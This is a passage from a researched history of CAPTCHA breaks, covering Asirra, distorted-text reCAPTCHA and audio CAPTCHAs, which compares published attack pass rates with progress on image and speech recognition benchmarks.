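By 2012 a much stronger attack existed. For *Cats and Dogs*, a paper mainly about recognizing breeds, Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues collected 7,349 pictures of 37 breeds from pet websites, Flickr and Google, and marked the position of each animal's head. They trained a cat-face detector and a dog-face detector on these pictures, then ran both on 24,990 Asirra photos they had not used for training. Comparing the two detectors' scores gave the right answer for 92.9% of the photos, enough to solve 42% of challenges on the first try.

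The detector they used was a deformable part model, a well-known design that represents an object as one large piece connected by imaginary springs to eight smaller ones. It looks for the arrangement that best fits the picture without stretching the springs too far. On images from the 2011 PASCAL VOC contest, the same design had an average precision of 31.7% for cats and 22.1% for dogs, against 54% for bicycles. Average precision is higher when a program finds more examples of an object and raises fewer false alarms.

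The contest scores of 31.7% and 22.1% gave little indication that the same method could tell cats from dogs more than 90% of the time. The contest required a program to find the animal's whole body anywhere in an ordinary scene. A cat's body can curl, stretch or disappear behind a cushion, which is more variation than the springs could accommodate, while its face keeps roughly the same layout.

Asirra's photos were also far easier than the contest's. Shelters had taken them to get an animal adopted, so the animal was usually the subject of the picture. The designers had also screened out confusing photos, such as those showing more than one pet, because people would have struggled with them. Only 1% of the 13,000 photos Golle sorted showed both animals or no recognizable animal. A program attacking Asirra also never had to decide whether a picture contained an animal, because the only possible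 answers were cat and dog.

The confusion between cats and dogs in the 2006 results has a similar explanation. Parkhi and colleagues observed that the popular benchmarks mostly contained categories that look nothing alike, such as airplanes and cats, so researchers competing on them had little reason to work on telling two furry animals apart. The designers of Asirra assumed the task was hard for computers, when little work had gone into it.

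The labelled photos that the designers released for testing were a better guide, because they were a benchmark for the same task as the CAPTCHA. Anyone could have trained a program on a few thousand of them, as Chellapilla and Simard had done with distorted text three years earlier. In 2007 the only published scores on this benchmark were the designers' own.

### ImageNet came after the break

The ImageNet contest, the benchmark most people now associate with progress in image recognition, began in 2010, after Golle's attack on Asirra. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a yearly competition with 1,000 object categories and more than a million training photos. Each program lists five guesses for a picture, and its top-5 error is the share of pictures for which all five are wrong.

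In 2012 the winning error fell to 16.4%. The winning program was a convolutional network with 60 million adjustable values, from the same family as the digit reader LeNet-5. The runner-up used older methods and had an error of 26.2%, hardly better than the 2010 winner. Most entrants switched to convolutional networks in 2013.

Pierre Sermanet, a former student of Yann LeCun, was one of the people who did so. His network, OverFeat, won the 2013 ImageNet contest for locating objects in pictures. The competition website Kaggle had meanwhile turned Asirra into a contest, to try "the latest computer vision and deep learning approaches" on the problem. Lopez (2013) reported in *Kaggle Contest Aims to Separate Cats from Dogs* that it opened on September 25, 2013 and would run until February 1, 2014, with a $76 donation to an animal charity as first prize. About two weeks in, the leading entry had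 96.7% accuracy and the next had 85.7%, a gap wide enough to raise suspicions of cheating. Sermanet won with 98.9%, according to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle*, and the second-placed entry also appears to have used a ready-made convolutional network.

The table sets these results beside ImageNet's. The pass rates for 2007, 2013 and 2014 are calculations from the item accuracy.

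| Year | Winning ImageNet top-5 error | Asirra photos labelled correctly | Asirra pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | No contest | 56.9% (designers' program) | 0.1% |
| 2008 | No contest | 82.7% (Golle) | 10.3% |
| 2010 | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | | |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 92.9% (Parkhi and colleagues) | 42% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 96.7% (early Kaggle leader) | 67% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 98.9% (Sermanet) | 88% |

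Asirra's designers would tolerate a success rate of 0.6% for automated attacks, and by that standard it was broken two years before the first ImageNet contest. Parkhi and colleagues also published their 42% success rate, achieved without a neural network, a few months before the 2012 ImageNet results came out. The drop in ImageNet error that year could therefore have signaled only the last stage, when programs went from solving fewer than half of the challenges to solving nearly as many as people did. The drop came more than a year before programs reached that level, and Kaggle's organizers evidently saw the connection.

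It would have been hard to predict a program's performance on Asirra from its ImageNet score, because a program that mistakes one breed of terrier for another can lose a point on ImageNet and still correctly label the photo as a dog. By 2014, Russakovsky and colleagues listed "dog" among the easiest categories for programs to find in a picture, though programs had done poorly on dogs in PASCAL VOC three years earlier.

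News of the earlier breaks spread slowly. Kaggle presented Golle's 82.7% as the state of the art in 2013, although Parkhi and colleagues had beaten it by ten percentage points the year before. *On Binary Classification with Single-Layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) still gave 82.7% as the best result before the contest. The contest page, reproduced on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face, also mentioned the experts' forecast of a 60% ceiling, which it described as "an informal poll conducted many years ago".

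Microsoft closed Asirra in October 2014, eight months after the contest ended. By then, no adjustment could have kept it useful. To hold Sermanet's program to a pass rate of 0.6%, a site would have had to show each visitor more than 460 photos, which would have taken almost 20 minutes at the original users' pace. But the contest may not have been the reason for the closure, since Microsoft had kept Asirra running for six years after Golle's attack.

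## 2011 to 2014: house numbers and the end of distorted text

Asirra never displaced distorted text, which most big websites still used in 2011. In 2005 the Microsoft group had forecast that once programs could recognize single letters, segmentation, or splitting a word into its letters, would still keep them out. Many designers acted on that forecast by squeezing letters together until they touched. Between 2011 and 2014 researchers found ways to read a word without first splitting it into letters, and this defense failed too.

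### Thirteen schemes out of fifteen

Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011), in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, tested a program called Decaptcha on the text CAPTCHAs of 15 popular websites and services, using 1,000 unseen challenges from each. They counted a CAPTCHA as broken if the program solved at least 1% of the challenges, because they thought the older threshold of 0.01% was too ambitious.

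By that standard Decaptcha broke 13 of the 15. Its pass rate was 2% on Skyrock, 25% on Wikipedia, 43% on eBay and 93% on Megaupload. The program had taken at least a year to build, but adapting it to the last three schemes took less than three hours and no new algorithm. It scored 0% on the test Google used on its own pages and on reCAPTCHA, a service that Google had bought in 2009 and that hundreds of thousands of other websites used. Decaptcha had passed Digg's test 20% of the time, but Digg had switched to reCAPTCHA by the time The Register's *Popular CAPTCHAs easily defeated* (2011) covered the study.

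Many modern methods read between 97% and 99.5% of MNIST digits correctly, so Bursztein and colleagues chose one of the simplest, which compares each character with stored examples. They wrote that recognition "was never the bottleneck". The schemes differed in how easily a program could guess where to cut the text into characters. eBay packed its characters together but always used six digits of about the same width, so a program could estimate where to cut. Google varied both the number and the width of its letters, which made the cuts hard to guess, and the Stanford researchers advised other designers to do the same.

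They also pointed to a way around the defense they were recommending. To pass Google's test, a program would have to recognize the letters without separating them, and they suggested a type of neural network that other researchers had described in 1993 for strings of digits. Chellapilla and Simard had called the same idea promising in 2004. Neither group tried it on a CAPTCHA.

reCAPTCHA was weaker than its 0% suggests. It showed each visitor two words. One came from a scanned book, and two reading programs had failed on it, so the visitor's answer helped to digitize the book. reCAPTCHA already knew the other word, and only that one decided whether the visitor passed. Baecher, Büscher and colleagues, in *Breaking reCAPTCHA*, compared the outline of the whole word with those of about 22,000 dictionary words, using the method that Mori and Malik had turned against Yahoo's test. Counting only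 the words that decided the outcome, they passed 12.7%, 5.9% and 11.6% of challenges on three successive versions, the last of them current in November 2010. So reCAPTCHA was already broken at the 1% level when Decaptcha failed on it. Decaptcha had to find the letters, and the Darmstadt group's program did not.

reCAPTCHA, the hardest scheme for Decaptcha, was also hard for people. In an earlier study, the Stanford group had measured human accuracy at 72% to 75% on reCAPTCHA, compared with 89% or more on four of the other schemes.

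### Single digits from the street

*Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Netzer, Wang and colleagues, 2011) introduced Street View House Numbers, or SVHN, a benchmark of more than 600,000 digits from Google's street-level photographs. The researchers meant it as a successor to MNIST, on which computers had reached essentially human accuracy. House numbers come in many typefaces and colors, and the photos add blur, shadows and odd angles.

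Netzer and colleagues released the data both as original pictures of complete house numbers and as single digits, each cropped and resized to a small square, as in MNIST. Their main comparison used only the cropped digits. Their best program read 90.6% of these correctly, compared with an estimated 98.0% for people. The researchers knew that reading single digits was only part of the job, since one wrong digit sends a map user to the wrong building. Their working system for Google found the digits in a separate step, by searching over possible places to cut the image.

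Other groups quickly improved accuracy on the cropped digits. *Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to House Numbers Digit Classification* (Sermanet, Chintala and LeCun, 2012) reported 94.85% with a convolutional network. By 2013 the best single network, by Ian Goodfellow and others, had reached 97.53%, about half a point below the human estimate.

### One network for the whole number

Goodfellow then joined members of Google's Street View and reCAPTCHA teams to work on complete numbers. Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013) explained in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that earlier systems located the number, cut it into digits and recognized each digit in separate steps. Their network did all three at once, without being given the position of any digit. It took in the picture and produced six outputs, one for the number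 of digits and one for each of up to five digits.

The program then picked the most probable number. In one idealized example, a photo shows the number 175 beside the edge of a door, which looks a little like another 1. The network assigns a probability of 0.9 to there being three digits and 0.09 to there being four. It assigns 0.9 to each of the digits 1, 7 and 5, and 0.2 to a fourth digit being 1. The probability of "175" is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, and the probability of "1751" is 0.09 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 1.3%, so the program outputs 175.

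| Year | System | Single digits read correctly | Whole numbers read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Netzer and colleagues | 90.6% | No score |
| 2012 | Sermanet and colleagues | 94.85% | No score |
| 2013 | Goodfellow's earlier network | 97.53% | No score |
| December 2013 | Goodfellow and colleagues | 97.84% | 96.03% |

On single digits, the new network improved the record for one network by 0.31 percentage points. Anyone following that score would have seen a small gain on a task already close to human level. The important change was in the last column, which had no earlier entries because, to the knowledge of Goodfellow and colleagues, everyone before them had cropped the digits. The uncropped pictures had been public for two years.

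The SVHN test set holds 26,032 digits in about 13,000 pictures, or about two per number. A program that finds every digit and names 97.84% of them correctly should read roughly 95.7% of two-digit numbers. The network read 96.03% of the numbers correctly, so separating the digits seems to have caused almost no extra errors, though errors that cluster in the worst photos could hide a small effect. In 2004, Chellapilla and Simard's program had found all the letters in only 10% of Google's CAPTCHAs.

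An operator could not have foreseen the reCAPTCHA break from the single-digit score. A program that reads 97.53% of letters correctly would pass an eight-letter CAPTCHA 82% of the time if it always found all the letters, and close to 0% of the time if it almost never did. reCAPTCHA's security therefore depended on how often a program could find the letters, which a test on cropped digits does not measure. By the time the benchmark had a whole-number score, the network that set it could also read reCAPTCHA. Later scores improved slowly. *Accurate, Data-Efficient, Unconstrained Text Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) lists a whole-number error of 3.96% for 2013 and 3.1% for 2018.

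Goodfellow and colleagues attributed their success mainly to depth. Their best network for house numbers had eleven hidden layers, while networks for cropped digits typically had two to four convolutional layers followed by one or two more layers. Accuracy on whole numbers rose as they added layers, and larger shallow networks did not match the deeper ones. They hypothesized that the early layers separated the digits and the later ones identified them. Deep networks had won the ImageNet contest in 2012, which gave informed observers grounds for optimism, but Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that before their demonstration it would have been reasonable to expect depth alone to be insufficient.

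### Easier than a house front

The same basic design correctly read 96.03% of the house numbers in the public dataset, 91% of those in a much larger private Google dataset, and 99.8% of the hardest distorted words in reCAPTCHA.

Google's internal photos were harder than the public set. They came from more than a dozen countries, and some of the numbers included characters other than digits. In the public set, people had marked where the digits were, so the researchers could crop closely around them. In the internal set, the network had to find the number in a larger picture without knowing how big the number would be. Many of the labels were also wrong, because Google's staff had typed in the numbers from larger images, and the crops that the network received sometimes left out a digit. Some of the 9% that the network got wrong were therefore errors in the labels.

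None of these problems affected the reCAPTCHA test. A program had distorted the text, so the right answer to each puzzle was known. The researchers gave the network one of the two words in each puzzle, cropped to a fixed size, and it had to return up to eight characters with the correct capitals. They trained it on millions of puzzles and tested it on 100,000 others, of which it misread about 200. If the words averaged six letters, it got about one letter in 3,000 wrong, compared with one digit in 46 on public house numbers.

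Distortions that make text hard for people to read can still be regular enough for a network to learn, given enough examples. A program that distorts letters probably produces far less variety than a real street, where a plant might happen to block a sign. A designer might overlook this and expect machines, like people, to find street numbers easy and struggle with reCAPTCHA.

Very few people outside Google could have run this experiment. In 2011, Bursztein and colleagues collected 11,000 challenges per scheme and paid people to label them. By their own estimate of human accuracy, about a quarter of such labels would be wrong for reCAPTCHA. Researchers could also make imitation puzzles, but the Stanford group's imitations of reCAPTCHA were too easy. People read 93% of them correctly, compared with 72% to 75% of the real ones. Google had the puzzles, the answers and the computing power. Training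 the network on the public house numbers took six days with ten copies running in parallel.

*The End is Nigh* (Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues, 2014) described a solver that needed much less computing power and data. Bursztein had by then moved to Google, but the solver ran on a laptop and learned from well under 1,000 labelled challenges per scheme. It tried many ways of dividing a word into letters, scored the letters each produced, and chose the reading with the best overall score. The researchers did not adjust it for any particular scheme.

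| Scheme | Pass rate of Decaptcha, 2011 | Pass rate of the general solver, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA | 0% | 23% |
| Baidu | 5% | 39% |
| CNN | 16% | 51% |
| Wikipedia | 25% | 28% |
| eBay | 43% | 51% |

The reCAPTCHA figure in the table is for the version in use in 2011. Google had made the distortions more aggressive by 2013, but the solver still passed 22% of the time. The abstract gives 33% for reCAPTCHA, which matches neither figure in the detailed results. A 2012 attack had reached 40.4% on the 2011 version, but its makers had tuned it to that scheme, and it could not solve CNN's CAPTCHAs.

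Bursztein and colleagues also mentioned experiments in which deep convolutional networks did at least as well as the general solver, and much better on some reCAPTCHA data when the training sets were large. The amount of labelled data probably explains much of the gap between 22% and 99.8%, though the methods also differed. An outsider could therefore have known by 2011 that scripts could pass reCAPTCHA more than 1% of the time, and by 2012 that they could pass it far more often, but only Google was in a good position to predict almost perfect reading.

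### What the public learned, and when

Google apparently knew by mid-2013 that it could teach computers to read the traditional CAPTCHA with 99.8% accuracy. According to The Next Web's *Meet Google’s ambitious new CAPTCHA* (December 2014), the company had discovered this a year and a half earlier and had reasoned that others could do the same.

The first public sign was Google's post *reCAPTCHA just got easier (but only if you're human)*, published on October 25, 2013. In it, Google acknowledged that advances in AI had narrowed the gap between people and machines at reading distorted text, but gave no accuracy figure. Google said reCAPTCHA would now rely on risk analysis, judging visitors by their behavior before, during and after the puzzle as well as by their answer. Visitors who seemed human would get easy puzzles made of numbers, and suspected scripts would get much harder ones. The distorted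 letters would serve "less as a test of humanity" and more as a way to observe how the visitor behaved.

Readers commenting under the post asked why anyone needed a puzzle if Google could already tell who was human. Others said the system had mistaken them for scripts. One website owner described needing 10 to 15 tries to solve a puzzle, and had stopped using reCAPTCHA to avoid driving visitors away. These are a few complaints from people annoyed enough to write, so they are weak evidence of how often the system was wrong, but they do show that its mistakes frustrated real users and could lose websites their visitors.

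Within days, Vicarious (2013), a San Francisco startup, said that its software could solve CAPTCHAs from Google, Yahoo, PayPal and others up to 90% of the time, and that text CAPTCHAs no longer worked as a Turing test. It claimed that its software needed very little data or computing power, unlike deep neural networks, which it described as brute force. The company published no technical details. In Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*, co-founder Dileep George called publishing papers "very constraining", and his co-founder D. Scott Phoenix said the company didn't want to give spammers ideas.

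Luis von Ahn, one of the inventors of the CAPTCHA, had heard as many as 50 such claims in a decade. He told Reuters that stories about computers breaking CAPTCHAs had appeared every six months since 2003 (The Independent, *US startup claims to have solved captchas in a breakthrough for AI*). Nils Nilsson of Stanford, who had taught George, thought the result was probably a good advance but wanted to know more. Yann LeCun pointed out that other researchers publish their results and use benchmarks so that people can compare methods, which a video demonstration did not allow.

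Skeptics had good reasons to doubt the announcement, but by then the general conclusion about text was sound. Vicarious published its model in the journal *Science* in 2017, and Inside Science's *Robots Break Popular ‘I Am Not a Robot’ Tests* reported that it could identify the warped text efficiently. Popular Science's *Software Learns To Crack CAPTCHAs* reported that the 2013 software could not handle the Street View numerals in the reCAPTCHA that Google had just unveiled. Google's own network had already learned to read that kind of image. Google was giving its most trusted visitors a puzzle that its own software could solve, which makes sense only if the answer no longer mattered much.

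Von Ahn also told the BBC that if the claims were true, websites might simply have to distort their text more, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Artificial intelligence firm claims to have cracked captchas* (2013). Bursztein and colleagues tested a version of this idea the following year. They generated six-letter CAPTCHAs at eight spacings, from letters that just touched to letters that overlapped by seven pixels. They paid people to solve 2,000 at each spacing and ran their solver on the same spacings. Squeezing the letters together lowered the solver's pass rate, but by the time it was close to zero, people's pass rate had fallen below 20%. Other kinds of distortion might hinder programs more than people, but with letter spacing the gap was too small to be useful.

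Goodfellow and colleagues' paper first appeared in December 2013. The wider public heard about the reCAPTCHA result the following spring, when Google published *Street View and reCAPTCHA technology just got smarter* on April 16, 2014. One reader, who reported solving about 90% of reCAPTCHAs, commented that they might now do worse than a computer. By then, about ten months had passed since the discovery, and nearly six since Google had publicly begun to change reCAPTCHA, but Engadget's headline the next day, *Google's latest Street View algorithm beats its bot-sniffing security system*, made the break sound sudden.

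### How much of reCAPTCHA survived

Google argued that reCAPTCHA still worked. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that none of their findings showed a loss of "anti-abuse effectiveness" in reCAPTCHA as a complete system. Vinay Shet, reCAPTCHA's product manager and a co-author of the paper, wrote in the April post that reading the text correctly "doesn't mean that reCAPTCHA itself is broken or ineffective", as quoted in New Atlas' *Google Street View tech can solve CAPTCHA puzzles*. He added that the findings had helped Google build further safeguards.

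The researchers measured how often a program could read a word, but even if a script reads every word, its behavior can still reveal that it isn't human. Nobody outside Google had this network. Google also served every puzzle from its own computers, so it could change the distortion on all websites at once, and attackers would then have to retrain their networks.

The argument is weaker when applied to the whole system. According to the same passage, distorted text had become much less useful as a test on its own. Losing one defense weakens a system unless that defense was already useless or another has improved enough to compensate. Google said its other defenses had improved, but published no pass rates for scripts against the complete system before or after the change. The people making the claim also ran the product. According to the security company Kaspersky, researchers later found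 flaws that let attackers influence the risk analysis.

The claim also means that the text half of reCAPTCHA no longer met von Ahn and colleagues' 2003 definition of a CAPTCHA. The other half, risk analysis, depends on signals that the operator observes and does not fully disclose, so readers of AI journals cannot judge how long it will keep working.

Bursztein and colleagues noted that judging visitors by their reputation is feasible only for large providers, because it requires extensive knowledge of network traffic and a large user base. A small website with its own distorted-text CAPTCHA had no equivalent fallback. *A simple generic attack on text captchas*, a later paper on the schemes of Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Amazon and others, reports pass rates of 5% to 77% using an ordinary desktop computer. The web page for the 2011 Decaptcha study by Bursztein and colleagues now carries a warning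 that the study's advice to designers is obsolete.

On December 3, 2014, Google replaced the distorted text for many visitors with a checkbox labeled "I'm not a robot". Shet (2014), in *Are you a robot?*, cited the 99.8% result and concluded that distorted text on its own was "no longer a dependable test". In the previous week, more than 60% of the reCAPTCHA traffic on WordPress and more than 80% on the games store Humble Bundle had received the new version. Visitors whom the risk analysis could not classify still had to solve a puzzle. One new puzzle asked them to pick out photographs that matched a clue, such as cats. Microsoft had shut down Asirra, its cat-and-dog photo CAPTCHA, two months earlier.

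## 2008 to 2019: audio CAPTCHAs and speech recognition

Blind people cannot solve visual CAPTCHAs, so many sites that use them also offer an audio version, in which the visitor types digits, letters or words spoken over noise. Google kept this option when it moved most visitors to a checkbox and risk analysis in 2014. Anyone who solved the audio version could skip the visual one, so an attacker only had to solve whichever was easier.

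People find audio CAPTCHAs hard. In 2008, the makers of reCAPTCHA put the human pass rate on its audio version at 70%. Listeners have to remember the digits while separating one voice from others in the background, whereas readers can study a distorted word for as long as they need. Pace seems to matter a great deal. Bao and colleagues gave 50 people a test of letters and digits with background noise and changes in pitch and speed, and 18% passed. When the same kind of test had a two-second pause between characters, 94% passed.

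### Small vocabularies, repeated noise

In *Breaking Audio CAPTCHAs* (2008), Tam, Hyde and colleagues, including Luis von Ahn, reported what they believed was the first formal security test of audio CAPTCHAs. They collected 1,000 challenges each from Google, the news-sharing site Digg and reCAPTCHA, trained standard machine-learning programs on 900 from each source and tested them on the other 100. As in attacks on distorted-text CAPTCHAs, the programs first located each digit or letter, then identified it.

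The best program got every character right in 67% of Google's challenges, 71% of Digg's and 45% of reCAPTCHA's. Tam and colleagues considered 5% enough to call a CAPTCHA broken. reCAPTCHA accepted answers with one wrong digit, so the program's pass rate there was up to 58%. If the errors had been spread evenly over reCAPTCHA's eight digits, accepting one wrong digit should have raised the pass rate from 45% to about 83%. The gain was much smaller, so the program must have made several errors in many of the recordings it failed.

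The three tests differed mainly in how much their recordings varied. Digg used one female speaker over a noise like running water. Google also used one speaker, and repeated the same background of voices played backward. reCAPTCHA used several speakers and more varied noise, and it resisted attack best.

In *The Failure of Noise-Based Non-Continuous Audio Captchas* (2011), Bursztein, Beauxis and colleagues tested the audio challenges of six sites. Their program, Decaptcha, had the same name as the Stanford group's text solver. An earlier version of the audio program had solved 75% of eBay's recordings in 2009. The 2011 version needed only about 300 labelled challenges and 20 minutes of training for the hardest schemes.

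The table's fourth column is aⁿ, calculated from the item accuracy. The fifth column covers only challenges in which the program found the right number of characters, and the last is calculated by counting all the other challenges as failures.

| Site | Characters | Item accuracy | Pass rate predicted by aⁿ | Pass rate on challenges attempted | Pass rate on all challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
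| Authorize.net | 5 | 96.1% | 82% | 87.3% | 87% |
| eBay | 6 | 92.5% | 63% | 82.9% | 71% |
| Microsoft | 10 | 89.6% | 33% | 49.0% | 39% |
| Yahoo | 7 | 74.7% | 13% | 45.5% | 45% |
| Digg | 5 | 76.8% | 27% | 40.8% | 41% |
| reCAPTCHA | 8 | 40.5% | 0.07% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The formula aⁿ gives too low an estimate for every site. Bursztein and colleagues explain that when a program misses the first digit of a recording, it puts all the later ones in the wrong place, so one miss counts as many errors. Errors also cluster in the noisiest recordings. For reCAPTCHA, the estimate is too low by a factor of about 20, which puts it below the group's 1% threshold when the actual rate is above it.

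reCAPTCHA did better than the others because it mixed in vocal sounds that resembled digits, about two per challenge. The program could not tell them from real digits when deciding where to cut the recording. Segmentation was again the strongest defense, and again it was hard on people. The researchers paid workers to transcribe 10,000 new challenges each from Microsoft, Yahoo and reCAPTCHA, and accepted an answer only if three workers agreed. That happened for about 10% of the challenges, and even then almost a third of the agreed answers for Microsoft were wrong. They left out Google's own test because they could not get reliable answers for it at all.

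### Six weeks in 2012

reCAPTCHA's audio was next to fall. A group of hackers called DC949 planned to present a solver named Stiltwalker at a security conference on May 26, 2012. According to DC949's *Stiltwalker* page, it solved 99.1% of challenges. It relied partly on a neural network trained on recordings that the group had solved by hand, and partly on reCAPTCHA's limited stock of challenges. Google changed the test two and a half hours before the release. Gizmodo's *How Hackers Nearly Took Down Google’s reCaptcha System* also reported the last-minute change.

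DC949 released a second version on June 30, with 60.95% accuracy, and Google changed the test 28 hours later. A third version followed on July 4, with 59.4% accuracy, and Google had replaced the vocabulary by July 7. The group then gave up on reCAPTCHA because its members had tried 30 of the latest recordings by hand and solved none.

Google responded within days by changing the test, but the changes also blocked people. In *Revised audio captcha is too difficult for most users* (Lynch, 2012), a website owner describes paying a blind tester who spent four hours on the revised test without passing once. Lynch's complaint dates from June 11, so it probably concerns the same version that DC949's program solved 59.4% of the time in July.

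### Telephone calls and spoken digits

Speech researchers mostly compare their systems by word error rate, which is the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number spoken. If someone says "call me back on Monday" and the program writes "call be back Monday", it has one wrong word and one missing word out of five, for a word error rate of 40%.

The best-known benchmark for everyday speech is Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers recorded in the early 1990s. In 1997, before any website had an audio CAPTCHA, Richard Lippmann of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory put the machine error rate on Switchboard at 43%, against about 4% for people. For strings of spoken digits recorded without noise, he gave a machine error rate of 0.72%, about one-sixtieth of the Switchboard rate.

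Error rates on telephone conversations fell after 1997 but changed little during most of the 2000s. In 2011, Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft replaced part of a standard recognizer with a deep neural network. With the same training data, the error rate on Switchboard calls fell from 23.6% to 16.1%. In October 2016, another Microsoft group reported 5.8%, compared with 5.9% for professional transcribers on the same calls. IBM researchers disputed the human figure in March 2017, measuring 5.1% for careful transcribers and 5.5% for their own system. Microsoft's system reached 5.1% that August.

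Tam and colleagues broke audio CAPTCHAs three years before the 2011 drop without using deep networks, and Bursztein and colleagues' programs did not use them either. Deep networks were unnecessary because solving an audio CAPTCHA is much easier than transcribing a conversation. A caller may use any of thousands of words, run them together, hesitate and change direction mid-sentence. CAPTCHAs of that period used 10 digits or 36 letters and digits, spoken separately, often by the same few people. The noise was computer-generated, and an attacker could collect as many samples of it as necessary.

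CAPTCHA designers did have a benchmark for noisy digits. Bursztein and colleagues trace the design of modern audio CAPTCHAs to a 2002 study by Greg Kochanski, Daniel Lopresti and Chilin Shih, who built artificial test recordings and concluded that people outperform speech recognizers when noise is added to digits. But like the commercial text readers, recognizers built for ordinary speech are much weaker than programs trained on a particular CAPTCHA. Bursztein and colleagues tested nine kinds of noise and found that steady or regular noise, such as echoes and simulated old equipment, may hinder people more than trained programs.

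### Free speech services

The early attackers all had to collect recordings, label them and train a program. By 2017, attackers could instead send the recordings to a company's speech recognition service. Naked Security (2017) reported in March that a researcher had beaten reCAPTCHA's audio challenge with Google's own service. No success rate was available, and the challenges were only four or five digits long. Google moved to ten-digit challenges with noise on each digit.

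Kevin Bock and other researchers at the University of Maryland had a program to solve the new version by mid-March. *unCaptcha* (Bock, Patel and Hughey) describes sending each digit to six free speech services and combining the answers by weighted vote. The researchers tested the program on 459 of reCAPTCHA's hardest challenges.

No single speech recognition service was accurate enough. The best one identified 56% of the digits correctly, and the best figure rose to 67% after the researchers translated words that sound like digits, such as "free" for three. reCAPTCHA accepted nine correct digits out of ten, so a program with 67% accuracy would pass about 10% of the time, which matches the measured rate. All six services together identified 93.4% of digits correctly and passed 85.15% of challenges. This is close to the 86% pass rate predicted by assuming that errors on different digits are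 independent. Under the same assumption, the pass rate would have been about 51% if Google had required all ten digits.

The program took 5.4 seconds per challenge, and the recordings lasted 19 seconds on average. Bock and colleagues told Google the day after they had a working version. By mid-July Google had improved its detection of automated browsers, but the method of reading the digits still worked. The Register's *Say what?* (2017) reported the result at the end of October, more than seven months after Google learned of it.

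These services performed far worse on the digits than the human-level Switchboard scores of a few months earlier might suggest. Some of the gap may come from the difference between a research system and a free product. But speech recognizers also depend heavily on context, which a distorted one-syllable recording lacks. The services were trained on general speech, so they often transcribed digits as ordinary words.

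Google then changed the digits to spoken phrases. According to a December 2018 note on the University of Maryland's *unCaptcha* page, the updated program succeeded about 90% of the time, more often than before. The new version needed only one request to one free service (The Register, 2019) and no longer had to cut the recording into pieces. The researchers said that Google's reCAPTCHA team knew about the attack and did not object to them releasing the code.

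Speech recognizers are built for and benchmarked on ordinary phrases, so the change to phrases removed the one thing that had made the services struggle. Tam and colleagues had recommended phrases in 2008 because people can use context to make out unclear words. Bock and colleagues expected a larger vocabulary to help in the short term, but they thought familiar phrases would not remain effective, because neural networks were learning to use context too.

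| Date of report | Speech system | Challenge | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Google's service | 4 or 5 digits | Not published |
| 2017 | Best single service | 10 digits | 10% |
| 2017 | Six services combined | 10 digits | 85% |
| December 2018 | One free service | Phrases | About 90% |
| January 2021 | Google's service | Google's current audio test | Over 97% |

The last row comes from Nikolai Tschacher, whose result The Hacker News (2021) described as a three-year-old method that still worked.

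Deep learning made this attack easier but wasn't necessary for it. Bock and colleagues also built a version that used no outside service. It compared each digit in a challenge with 2,500 stored examples (250 of each digit), using a description of sound that engineers had standardized for mobile phones in 2003, and it passed 51% of the ten-digit challenges. So a patient attacker could probably have broken the 2017 test with methods that predate the 2011 drop in word error rate. The speech services mainly spared attackers the work of labelling and training.

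### Audio tests in 2026

Programs that answer questions about sound can now attempt audio CAPTCHAs without special preparation. In *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models*, Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026) tried 30 challenges from each of seven schemes. Qwen2-Audio, an openly available model, passed 97% of Google's challenges, and a transcription service from OpenAI passed 80%. On the tests of MTCaptcha and Arkose Labs, two CAPTCHA companies, the best program passed 47%.

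Ding and colleagues report that people solved 23% of Google's recordings on the first try. This understates a typical listener's success rate, because three people heard each recording and the researchers counted only the one who needed the most attempts. If the three listeners' results were independent, the average person would have passed about 62% of the time on the first try, still well below the programs' success rate. More than half of the 63 participants were visually impaired, so the comparison includes people who depend on the audio version.

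Several designers have tried to make recordings that confuse machines but not people. Bao and colleagues tested nine earlier schemes, including four of these designs, and people passed those four 6% to 38% of the time. The best attack passed at least 45% of the challenges in all nine schemes. This compares the strongest of many attacks with the average listener, but an attacker can choose the strongest attack.

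Websites can't simply drop audio CAPTCHAs. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Attacks as Defenses* that speech-to-text had made them ineffective, but that the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, names them as important for accessibility.

### What the speech scores could have told an operator

In 2007, programs still misheard about a quarter of the words in telephone calls on a widely followed benchmark, but that result already suggested that short audio CAPTCHAs were vulnerable. A program that gets 23.6% of words wrong would still get eight in a row right about 12% of the time if its errors were independent. Nobody seems to have published this calculation before Tam and colleagues broke three audio CAPTCHAs. Digits are also easier to recognize than conversation, although added noise could undo that advantage, as it did on reCAPTCHA in 2011, when Decaptcha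 identified only 40% of the digits correctly.

By 2011, Bursztein and colleagues had concluded that recordings of separate digits under the usual kinds of noise were "inherently insecure". It was harder to forecast when attackers could do without training data. Microsoft's human-level result came five months before the Maryland group's program and 26 months before a single free service could pass reCAPTCHA's audio about 90% of the time. The later date also depended on Google's switch to phrases, which nobody could have predicted from speech benchmarks.

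An operator could have measured how often the public speech services solved its audio CAPTCHA by sending them a few hundred of its own recordings every month, at almost no cost. It did not need to forecast the date of a break from the Switchboard benchmark. Google was especially well placed to do this, since it ran both reCAPTCHA and one of the services that could solve it.

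## 2014 to 2024: street objects in image grids and object detection

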